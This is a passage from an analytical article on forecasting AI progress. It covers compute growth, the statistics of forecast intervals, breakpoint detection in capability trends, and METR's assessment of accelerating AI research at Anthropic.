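Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins. AI already contributes to AI research, and METR's eight-parameter model of research automation includes this feedback. A long delay forecast by the compute model should therefore be presented as conditional on research staying limited by compute.

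### Compute growth and spending plans in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed data-centre capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold rise in computing power over the two years, which is faster than the rise in electrical capacity because newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI has also committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

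These figures allow a rough check of the model. Compute rose 17-fold in two years, or 2.04 doublings a year, so the equation predicts that the horizon should double every 6.6 months. METR's estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days, or 4.3 months. The true mismatch is probably larger, because the 17-fold figure includes compute used to serve customers, and R&D had a smaller share in 2025 than in 2024. Anthropic had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet its Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were among the models with the longest horizons. The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has therefore risen from about 0.9 in the model to about 1.4, most likely because of reasoning models, and a forecaster has to decide whether it will stay that high.

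Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow, partly because the leading companies will run out of chips to take over from other users. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the world's total within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

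The other reason is construction time. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion have to wait longer each time. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as when xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

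Developers can also postpone the effect on new models by moving compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, mostly on experiments. Suppose training takes a tenth of a company's R&D compute and the company doubles that share. Training compute doubles while experimental compute falls by a ninth, so the horizon ends up about 30% longer in the model above. But the company can double the share only about three times before it runs out of experiments to cut.

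OpenAI has changed its plans repeatedly since Whitfill and colleagues used one. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that early in 2026 the company expected to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. OODA Loop's *An inside look at OpenAI and Anthropic's finances ahead of their IPOs* gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028. Both articles give an expected cash burn of $85 billion for 2028, so their figures probably come from the same plan. If so, the plan leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030, an average of $111 billion a year, so spending stops growing after 2028.

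Compute would still grow, because chips get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Combined with the plan, this means compute would grow about threefold in 2027, 2.8-fold in 2028 and, if spending then stays flat, 1.5-fold a year afterwards. The table applies these rates to a horizon of 27 hours at the end of 2026.

| Scenario | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
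|---|---|---|
| Horizon keeps doubling every four months | Late 2027 | 2031 |
| OpenAI's plan, 1.4 horizon doublings per compute doubling | Early 2028 | 2040 |
| OpenAI's plan, 0.9 horizon doublings per compute doubling | Late 2028 | 2049 |

The slowdown barely affects month-long tasks, because AI reaches them before spending levels off. For 125-year tasks, the plan adds 9 years with the higher ratio and 18 with the lower one. The 2033 forecast for month-long tasks now looks much too late. It would be right only if the horizon doubled about every 28 months from now on, which is slower than the last row implies even for the period of flat spending.

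The later dates also depend on a spending plan that may already be out of date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. It had earlier announced commitments of more than $1.4 trillion over an unspecified number of years. Stan (2026) reports that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion for 2026–2030. Some of the increase from $600 billion may come from counting infrastructure as well as compute. If much of it is new research spending in 2029 and 2030, compute growth won't slow as sharply as the table assumes, and the 2040 and 2049 dates are too late even without help from AI researchers.

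## Putting an interval around the forecast

Each compute scenario gives one date, but a forecast based on one compute path and one curve could still be wrong for five reasons. Each measured time horizon is noisy. Only a few frontier models come out each year, so a single unusual one can tilt the fit. Partly as a result, the slope is uncertain, and the resulting error grows the further ahead the forecast extends. Future progress will also bring shocks, such as a new training method or a failed training run. Finally, the curve may have the wrong shape. Most published intervals cover only some of these errors.

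### What a bootstrap captures

Researchers usually calculate intervals for time horizons with a bootstrap. They refit the model to thousands of random resamples of the data, in which some items repeat and others drop out, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. METR does this for its doubling time.

METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks, about 80 in the current suite, so resampling tasks individually would overstate how much independent information they contain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) therefore resampled families first, then tasks within them, then individual attempts. Repeating this 10,000 times gave an interval of 166 to 240 days around the estimated doubling time of 207 days. The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the slope, because a sample with unusually easy tasks raises all the horizons together,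 which has less effect on the slope.

| Source of error | Does resampling tasks and attempts capture it? |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, luck in individual attempts | Yes |
| Errors in the human times | No |
| Few frontier models | Only if the forecaster resamples models too |
| Uncertain slope | Only the part due to tasks and attempts |
| Future shocks | No |
| Wrong curve | No |

The second row matters because every resample uses the same recorded task lengths. METR (2026) confirmed in its March note that its intervals leave out the noise in those lengths. The bootstrap also misses any consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks, which could distort the measured speedup in 2025, according to a January note from METR (2026).

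Kwa and colleagues also tested how far the forecast date for month-long tasks moved when they resampled the models, changed settings in the analysis or added noise to the human times. The result was an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from whether the tasks represent real work, neither of which the interval included. When they used only the trend from 2024 and 2025, based on seven frontier models, half the probability fell in 2027 or earlier, before the original interval began.

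The shaded band on a chart of time horizons may show only the uncertainty in the fitted line, not the range where the next model is likely to fall. This is the case in *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

To include future shocks, a forecaster has to decide what happens after one. Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, so that one unit is a doubling. A fitted line with independent errors is

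y(t) = a + μt + e(t)

where μ is the growth per step and e(t) is an error that affects only one date. If a model lands above the line this year, next year's forecast stays on the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here each shock n(t) permanently changes the level, and growth continues from there. AI data probably contain both kinds of error. An overestimated horizon is a temporary error, since it doesn't make the next model better. The arrival of reasoning models was a lasting shock, because later models kept the gain.

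For the random walk, the forecast error after t steps has two parts. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation s, their variances add up to s²t. The forecaster also has to estimate μ as the average of m past changes. That average has variance s²/m, and its error counts t times over, which contributes s²t²/m. Together they give the result that Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used for technology costs:

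variance = s² × (t + t²/m)

The uncertain slope and the new shocks contribute equally to the forecast's uncertainty when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back. Beyond that, the slope contributes more. The average of the past changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so an unusual final model affects both the starting point of the forecast and its slope.

The forecaster must also estimate s. An estimate based on few past changes could easily be too small, so Farmer and Lafond replaced the normal distribution with Student's t, which has wider tails. This t distribution has m − 1 degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating s.

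### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of products ranging from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals. They repeatedly took a past date as the present, fitted the model to the latest six years of data (five yearly changes), and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They compared 6,391 of these forecasts with the actual costs.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. In their corrected model, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. For long records and distant forecasts, this multiplies the variance by

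(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

Choosing θ = 0.63 to match the observed errors makes the multiplier about 1.9. Averaging estimates from the individual technologies gave a θ of only 0.25, so correlation may not fully explain the size of the errors. Still, a single value of θ matched the errors at nearly all forecast distances up to 20 years, and the errors closely followed the predicted t distribution.

The cost records include several breaks in trend, so the hindcast errors include the forecast error such breaks cause. Intervals based on how closely a curve fits past data don't capture this error, and Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found them too narrow.

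The test is limited as evidence about AI because it covers costs, whereas a time horizon measures capability. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the improvement over the full record wasn't statistically significant. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop, so the remaining trends may look more dependable than they were. Even for the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

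*How predictable is technological progress?* found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks, with the yearly shock typically about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement. If that ratio held for a time horizon that doubles 2.5 times a year, s would be almost two doublings. None of the 53 technologies improved nearly that fast, so this extrapolation is only a reason not to assume that rapid progress is smooth.

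Other forecasters set the width of their intervals directly from past errors. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) does this for life expectancy. It subtracts the average error at each forecast horizon, lets the remaining uncertainty grow with the square root of the horizon, and rescales the intervals so that they would have contained the intended share of past outcomes. AI forecasters have few past forecasts to calibrate against. INET Oxford, which produced much of the work on technology costs, has a programme that will also cover AI performance.

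Even well-tested methods can give wide intervals. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with 90% confidence. The upper bound is 16 times the lower bound.

### A worked interval

Suppose a forecaster has seven yearly measurements of the best time horizon, and therefore six changes. The changes vary around their average with a standard deviation of half a doubling. For a forecast three years ahead,

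variance = 0.5² × (3 + 3²/6) = 1.125

and the standard deviation is √1.125, or about 1.06 doublings. With five degrees of freedom, a 95% range extends 2.57 standard deviations either side of the forecast. That is 2.7 doublings, or a factor of 6.6. If the central forecast is 100 hours, the range runs from 15 to 660 hours. A normal distribution would have given a factor of only 4.2 either way.

This table compares the random walk with a fitted line, using the same yearly variation in each column. Each number is the factor by which the outcome could be above or below the forecast at 95% confidence.

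| Years ahead | Fitted line, independent errors | Random walk | Random walk, correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 100 | 420 |

A year ahead, the choice between the fitted line and the random walk hardly matters. At ten years, the fitted line gives a usable range, while the random walk's range is too wide to be of much use, although both are based on the same amount of observed variation. The last column is approximate because Farmer and Lafond found their correction reliable only with more than about 15 past changes.

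*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended its trend by three years and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, which falls between the ratios of 7 for the fitted line in the example and 44 for the random walk. The paper cautions that its extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend.

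The formula also treats the latest measurement as exact. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings, nearly as much as three years of shocks in the example. Adding the two variances would raise the total standard deviation to 1.42 doublings, but this counts some noise twice, because measurement errors have already made the yearly changes look more variable. An overestimate raises one year's change and lowers the next, so measurement errors make consecutive changes negatively correlated, the opposite of the pattern in the cost data. With a long record, a forecaster could use this negative correlation to separate measurement noise from real shocks, but six changes aren't enough.

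Forecasts driven by compute have the same two kinds of error. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, derived the equivalent formula for costs that fall as cumulative production rises:

variance = s² × (t + (total future growth in the input)² / (sum of squared past growth rates))

If the input grows at the same steady rate as before, the variance is exactly the same as for a forecast based on time. If the growth rate halves, the second term falls to a quarter of its size, because the forecast depends less on the estimated slope. Lafond and colleagues assumed that future production was known. A forecaster who assumes that future compute is known gets an interval for one compute path, and still has to repeat the calculation over a range of paths.

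### From a level to a date

The forecaster turns a range of levels into a range of dates by finding when the top and bottom of the range each first reach the target. The range of dates depends heavily on the growth rate. Both rows below use the random walk from the example and a target that the central forecast reaches in three years.

| Growth per year | Distance to target | 95% range for arrival |
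|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 9 doublings | 2.2 to 4.1 years |
| 1 doubling | 3 doublings | 1.3 to 9.2 years |

Fast growth makes dates more predictable because a given error in the level shifts the date by less. The range of dates extends further on the late side because uncertainty about the level keeps growing over time. If growth averages less than about half a doubling a year, the lower bound on the level never reaches a distant target, so the interval has no latest date.

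Half a doubling is probably too small a shock for AI. The five models in the earlier worked fit and the 27-hour measurement from November 2026 give six points over 56 months. The gaps between them are uneven, so the estimate divides each squared deviation from average growth by the length of its gap. It gives average growth of 2.5 doublings a year and a shock size of about 0.87 doublings a year.

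Month-long tasks are 2.6 doublings away from 27 hours. The central date is December 2027, with a 95% range from April 2027 to April 2030. If the only uncertainty were METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, the range would be August 2027 to January 2028. Most of the extra width comes from future shocks and from having only five changes to estimate their size. The six points are a rough selection, and the last comes from a different set of tasks, so the exact dates matter less than the difference between a five-month range and a three-year one.

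### When every data point is a record

Some trends are fitted only to record-setting models, as in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The measurements in such a fit tend to be too high, because a model is more likely to set a record if its time horizon is overestimated.

Suppose three models are equally capable and their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of one doubling. On average, the highest of the three measurements will exceed the true horizon by 0.85 doublings, a factor of 1.8. If this bias were constant, it wouldn't affect the slope. But it grows if measurements become noisier or if METR tests more models each year, which makes the trend look too steep. METR's measurements of frontier models have become noisier, although the errors that models share reduce the effect.

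Sports statisticians have the same difficulty. *How much can a human being lift?* (2026) criticises points systems in swimming and weightlifting that score athletes against world records, because a record is a random extreme. Some statisticians model only the top performances with methods designed for extremes, and others model the whole population. An AI forecaster could take the second approach by fitting to the scores of all the leading developers' models and estimating the frontier from that fit, instead of selecting models by their measured scores.

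In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) made an early attempt to forecast AI records. They began with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its series of records are much longer than those of AI benchmarks. They split the problem into predicting when the next record will arrive and how large the improvement will be.

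The simplest theory of records treats each attempt as a random draw from a fixed distribution. If the current record is in the top 10% of attempts, beating it takes ten more attempts on average. The new record will typically be in the top 5%, so beating that takes about 20. At a constant rate of attempts, the gaps between records should therefore grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 each time in the long run. Erdil and Sevilla found nothing like this in speedrunning or in AI benchmarks, where the gaps stayed about the same or lengthened slowly. AI records therefore can't be just random draws from a fixed distribution, and the theory is a poor basis for a forecast interval.

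Erdil and Sevilla had more success with the size of improvements. They left out the last improvement on each of 254 AI benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. Their average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement, which is a low standard. The top of the 95% range for the size of the next improvement was still about 54 times the bottom. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* concludes that improvements ten times larger than recent ones should happen about one time in 50.

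Those results use benchmark data up to November 2021 and measure improvement in error rates, so the numbers don't apply to time horizons. But if jumps in the time horizon vary as much, a random walk with normally distributed shocks will understate the chance of a sudden large advance.

### Combining several curves

None of these intervals allows for a wrong curve. The usual remedy is to give each plausible curve a weight and combine their probability distributions. If curve i has weight wᵢ and gives probability pᵢ that a milestone arrives by some date, the combined probability is

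p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

When forecasts from several curves are combined, the variance of the date is the average variance within the curves plus the variance between their central dates. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's straight line and quadratic give central dates for 125-year tasks that are 31 months apart. If both distributions are roughly normal, their intervals imply standard deviations of about 7 and 11 months. With equal weights, the combined standard deviation is about 18 months, and nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from disagreement between the curves. More precise measurements of the kind already available would reduce only the variance within the curves, unless they also showed which curve was right.

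Averaging the two central dates would give March 2031 and hide the disagreement between them. If one trend plateaus below the milestone, it gives no date to average. The forecaster can instead state the probability that the milestone never arrives, and give a range of dates for the case in which it does.

When the curves fit the data equally well, the forecaster has to choose their weights mostly by judgement. Equal weights favour whichever possibility has the most curves, so a forecaster who tries three accelerating curves and one plateau gives acceleration three-quarters of the weight. It is better to divide the weight first between broad possibilities (steady growth, acceleration, slowdown) and then between the curves within each, and to show how the forecast changes under other reasonable weights.

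The list of curves will still be incomplete. A forecaster can reserve some weight, u, for curves that nobody has written down, without pretending to know what they predict. If the listed curves together give probability p, the overall probability lies between

(1 − u) × p and (1 − u) × p + u

If we reserve 20% of the probability for the possibility that none of the listed curves is right, their 60% chance of arrival by 2032 becomes a range of 48–68%. A 95% interval from those curves is then guaranteed to contain only 76% of the total probability, and fitting the curves more precisely cannot raise that guaranteed minimum above 80%.

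## Detecting a change in the trend and forecasting across it

When a trend changes, data from before the change narrow the interval around a forecast without making the forecast more accurate. From the 1990s onwards, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most large failures of economic forecasts to shifts in the level or growth rate of a series. They found that poor estimates of how variables affect one another mattered much less.

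Suppose a forecaster extends the line y = a + μt, and just after the forecast the level shifts by λ and the growth rate by δ. After t years, the error (apart from ordinary noise) is

error = λ + δ × t

If the growth rate changes by δ, the forecast error keeps increasing, as it does with any wrong slope. Clements and Hendry favoured forecasts that restart from the latest observation, as the random walk does. Restarting removes the error from a shift in level, λ, as soon as one observation arrives after the shift. It doesn't remove the error from δ, which the forecaster can estimate only by watching the new growth rate for a while.

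### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest model of a change in growth is a line with one bend:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the bend. The last term is zero before τ, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterwards. The forecaster fits a, b and c by least squares for each of many possible dates and keeps the date with the smallest total squared error.

Epoch AI looked for a change in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It tried 5,000 dates for the change, leaving out the first and last tenth of the period. The best fit put the change at 8 April 2024, with the index rising by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after.

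A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. Two standard scores therefore charge for each extra parameter:

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

In these formulas, n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the total squared error. A lower score is better. With 17 points, each parameter adds 2 to the Akaike criterion (AIC) and 2.8 to the Bayesian one (BIC). Epoch AI counted two parameters for the straight line and four for the bent one, including the date of the bend. The bend still lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which implies it cut the squared error by roughly 40%.

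When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. The size of the change is less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

That interval ends before the first reasoning model came out in September 2024, but reasoning models could still have caused the change. The bend probably comes early because the fitted line can change slope but can't jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden gain as well as faster growth, the line has to start climbing faster before their release to reach the higher level in time. A jump of about three points in September would be enough to put the bend in April, so the fitted date is a poor guide to when the cause arrived.

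### The cost of searching for the date

Choosing the date of a break after looking at the data makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is, because each date tried is another chance for noise to look like a break. Suppose the true trend is straight, and a forecaster tests for a bend at one date fixed in advance, using a threshold that gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the forecaster instead tries every date in the middle four-fifths of the record and keeps the one with the strongest evidence, the same threshold gives a false alarm roughly one time in five, assuming a long record with independent errors.

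A rough version of the same calculation for Epoch AI's result suggests that, if the trend had really been straight, noise would have produced such a large improvement less than 1% of the time if the date was fixed beforehand, and about 4% of the time if the date was found by searching. This still supports a break, but less strongly than the first figure suggests. Even 4% may be too low, because each record has to beat the last, so successive records are not independent.

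The safest remedy is to choose the date of the change on grounds other than the data, such as the release of a new kind of model, and then wait for data that played no part in the choice. Judging by the quality of Epoch AI's fit, individual record-setting models lie two or three points from the line, and an extra seven points a year would take four or five months to add up to that gap. METR's time horizon shows a similar delay. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report in March 2025 mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. Ten months later, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

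### Eight curves on four measures

Comparing a straight line with a bent line can't show whether progress changed suddenly or sped up gradually. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study that tested eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. The curves were a straight line, a line with an optional bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth accelerating curves, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

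Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors on the AI models that followed, then added one observation and repeated the process. For its main score, Epoch AI used the error up to six months ahead, a horizon it chose before seeing the results. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between records so that a busier release schedule would not look like faster progress.

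Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study leaves the current growth rate uncertain.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained their models for. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change in the trend.

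The three results in favour of acceleration aren't independent, because they cover many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. A forecaster has much less reason to assume the faster trend for work that is harder to mark.

The test also favours curves that forecast well over six months. In that time, lines rising 8 and 15 points a year diverge by only 3.5 points, not much more than the scatter of individual models. The winning pair of lines also would not have helped anyone predict the break. No reasoning model had come out when the test on the ECI began in June 2024, so there was nothing to fit the second line to.

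### What the break does to a three-year forecast

Over three years, the forecast depends more on which slope is used than on the uncertainty within either slope. The ranges below come from Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two slopes.

| Slope assumed | Gain in three years | Range from the interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year, as before April 2024 | 24 points | 18–33 |
| 15 points a year, as since then | 45 points | 39–54 |

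The two ranges don't overlap, and their central forecasts differ by 21 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of April 2025. A forecaster in early 2024 who carefully fitted the previous two years and reported 18–33 points would have fairly represented the uncertainty in that fit, but the slope would have been wrong.

### One model, two slope ratios

Anthropic faced the breakpoint problem in April 2026 in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card, explains that Anthropic looks for acceleration by splitting the trend at an earlier model and dividing the slope after the split by the slope before it.

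| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The estimates of earlier growth are almost the same, so the difference comes from the later segment. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and, judging by Anthropic's chart, scored about eight points higher, a gain that would previously have taken six months. Dividing a gain by such a short time magnifies any error in it. If the score for Mythos Preview were two points too high, a slope measured from Opus 4.6 would be about 12 points a year too steep, compared with about five for a slope measured from Opus 4.5. Such an error is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview's ability precisely.

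A single high score can be a measurement error, a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Forecasters can distinguish these only by looking at the scores of later models. If it was an error, later scores return to the old trend line. If it was a one-off jump, they follow a parallel line above the old one, and if growth sped up, they rise further and further above it. Anthropic announced the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score was on the old line. But it was a smaller kind of model, so its score didn't rule out faster growth among the largest ones. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

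### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Much more evidence was available seven months later, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

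METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to thezvi, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that the slope of Anthropic's index rose 1.9-fold (interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers sampling error for one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

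The estimate depends substantially on the newest models. Anthropic had put the ratio at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi concedes that without them, one could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The last points in a record have the most influence on its final slope, and in this case those points come from models that outsiders can't test.

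Unreleased models can distort a trend in another way. If a forecaster dates older models by their public release and the newest by the end of training, the newest points shift left on the chart and the trend line steepens. With a two-month gap between the end of training and release, a year's normal progress would appear to have taken ten months, an apparent speedup of 1.2 times. Any comparison between internal and public models needs to use the same kind of date for both.

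METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

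The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a ratio of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August the company reported a speedup of less than two. METR analysed the private figures and got 1.97, according to the careers and research organisation 80,000 Hours. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether the true ratio is above 2, and a different baseline would change the ratio even if current progress stayed the same. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the threshold. 80,000 Hours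 reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Why Anthropic may have sped up

METR guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but considers this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but Infobae notes that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and speeding up one person's tasks doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

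A larger model could have produced part of the apparent change in slope. Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which would normally bring a one-off gain. 80,000 Hours reports that after allowing for a jump, Ord finds progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. Both figures are lower than 1.9 largely because they allow the fitted line to jump. Ord's explanation is compatible with METR's finding about compute, because a company can do an unusually large training run after a pause without raising its average rate of growth.

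The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR has indicated that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously, so it's reasonable to give the estimate more weight than the chart alone would justify. But this doesn't help a forecaster choose between a jump and a change in slope, and that choice matters a great deal over three years.

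After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. In this account, the industry's 2024 break was a break in OpenAI's trend, and Anthropic's trend had a break of about the same size only in late 2025. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed only once, so no company's quadrupled. The second break might therefore be Anthropic getting the gain from large-scale training in reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

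If so, a different company has taken the lead, and the frontier as a whole need not have sped up again. Revenue shows how the mix of companies can affect a combined trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over the period, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As the faster-growing company became a larger part of the total, total growth sped up even if neither company's growth did.

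Some of the evidence fits nostalgebraist's account. METR's ratio falls to 1.4 with every developer included, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth before the break may have been unusually slow. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index was rising steadily, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden speedup at every company that uses AI for research. On the other hand, before its break Anthropic's index rose by 15.5 points a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the whole frontier after the 2024 break. Anthropic may therefore already have been moving at the faster pace, but the two scales match only loosely, because few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the public ones.

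The speedup began in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. That ability could have sped up research, or it could have resulted from better reasoning training, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right, but their predictions differ. If Anthropic was catching up, its slope should stay near its new value and other companies should show no second break. If AI is driving the change by speeding up research, the slope should keep rising as AI takes over more of the work, and companies with comparable models should speed up too.

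On current evidence, Anthropic's progress on easily marked tasks has probably sped up by a factor between 1.4 and 2. The evidence that the whole frontier has doubled its pace again is considerably weaker. A forecaster interested in the best model from any company should start from a factor of 1.4 and treat a factor of 2 as a serious alternative.

### How much old data to keep

Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in 2007 that using some data from before a break in a trend can improve forecasts made after it. The older data bias the estimate of current growth but also make it less noisy, and the reduction in noise may help the forecast more than the bias hurts it.

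A simple case shows where the balance lies. Suppose yearly growth varies randomly with standard deviation s, and average growth changed by δ at a known date. There are n₀ years of data from before the change and n₁ from after it. Averaging only the later years gives an expected squared error of s²/n₁ in the estimated growth rate. Averaging all the years gives

(δ × n₀ / (n₀ + n₁))² + s² / (n₀ + n₁)

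where the first term is the bias and the second the noise. Setting the two errors equal and simplifying shows that the full record does better when

|δ| < s × √(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two averages, so old data are worth keeping when the change is smaller than that error.

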